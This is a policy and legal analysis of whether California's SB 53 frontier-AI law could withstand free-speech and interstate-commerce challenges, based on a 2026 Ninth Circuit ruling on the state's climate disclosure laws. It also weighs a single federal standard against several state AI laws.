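The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws is probably the best available guide to how it would treat SB 53. Business groups had challenged SB 253, which requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261, which requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

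Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges treated disclosure of emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and let that duty stand. But they found that California probably could not make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, and that SB 261 was probably unconstitutional in full. SB 261 requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to judge how climate change should shape their business.

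The state's evidence affected the ruling. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court credited studies in which mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%. California had no such evidence for supplier emissions. The ruling was split and decides only whether to suspend the laws during the case, so a larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court could still change it.

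### Is a framework or an incident report more exposed?

A safety framework is similar in many ways to the climate-risk report. A developer must describe how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe that has never happened, and must cover ten topics chosen by the state. AI regulation is also politically contested, as Trump's order shows.

California would have decent answers. A framework describes the company's own rules, much like the existing moderation policies that the judges in *X Corp. v. Bonta* thought a state could require companies to publish. The framework also concerns the company's own products, and business customers may use it to choose a supplier. Letting developers set their own thresholds makes SB 53 weak as a safety rule, but it helps the law in court because developers don't have to adopt the state's opinion of how dangerous AI is.

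If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the framework duty would probably fail. California has no studies showing that published frameworks reduce catastrophic risk, and the court could also say, as it did on climate, that the state should regulate the harm directly. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed as too blunt, would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Such a ban compels no speech, so it would have been easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than the framework duty in the lighter law he signed.

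An incident report looks much safer, because it concerns a past event in the company's own operations, like an emissions figure. Companies have filed accident reports with governments for decades, and courts rarely treat them as a free-speech problem. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, also sees less legal risk in reports to regulators than in public disclosure, though confidentiality did not save the children's reports. A challenger could argue that an incident report isn't commercial speech because no customer or investor reads it. The deception category is the most open to challenge, because it makes the developer judge whether an event "materially" increased catastrophic risk. A list of observable events, as LawAI proposes, would remove the need for that judgement.

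The transparency report contains both facts, such as "the model scored 70% on a virology test," and predictions, such as "the risk of catastrophe is low." Frameworks with precise thresholds would contain more facts and fewer opinions than today's, so they would be easier to defend in court.

SB 53 has a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of the act if they strike down one part. If a court struck down the framework duty, developers would also no longer have to follow a framework or summarise the assessments made under it. The incident reports, whistleblower protections and ban on false statements would remain. New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so a ruling there would influence their federal judges but not bind them. The largest developers seem unlikely to sue, since several supported these laws. xAI or a trade association is more likely to.

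Critics also argue that state AI laws burden trade between states. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 53, makes this case but acknowledges that the Supreme Court recently narrowed the doctrine against such burdens. In 2023 the Court upheld California's animal-welfare rules for pork, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 treats developers inside and outside California alike, so this objection looks weaker than the free-speech one.

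### One federal standard or several state laws?

Three states have frontier AI laws, most of their wording is the same, and start-ups are exempt from most of the duties. The burden on frontier developers is therefore much lighter than Trump's order implies when it argues that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The differences between the state laws may grow, though, as New York writes regulations, Illinois adds audits and California revises its definitions.

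The better argument for a federal standard is that the federal government has more power. It can handle classified information, act against a company anywhere in the country and negotiate with other governments. A federal law could also give one well-staffed office the investigative authority that California's officials lack. But it would not settle the free-speech question, because a federal duty to publish a framework compels the same speech as a state one.

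Supporters of the state laws reply that there is no federal law to replace them. Newsom defended SB 53 when he signed it by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. CSIS argues that the states are useful test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. The Hugging Face attack, for example, exposed the gap in California's definition of an incident within seven months, and the state began working to close it in September. A three-year bar on enforcing or writing such laws would have stopped that work.

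Congress could avoid the trade-off by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, as it often does in environmental law. Developers would still face some differences between states, which advocates of a single standard most want to avoid. If Congress insists on full preemption, a sensible condition would be the one SB 53 uses for incident reports, under which the federal standard replaces the state's only if it is at least as strict. The House draft might come close to meeting that condition because it includes audits and disclosure duties, but the ten-year moratorium would not have, because it had no federal duties to replace the state laws.
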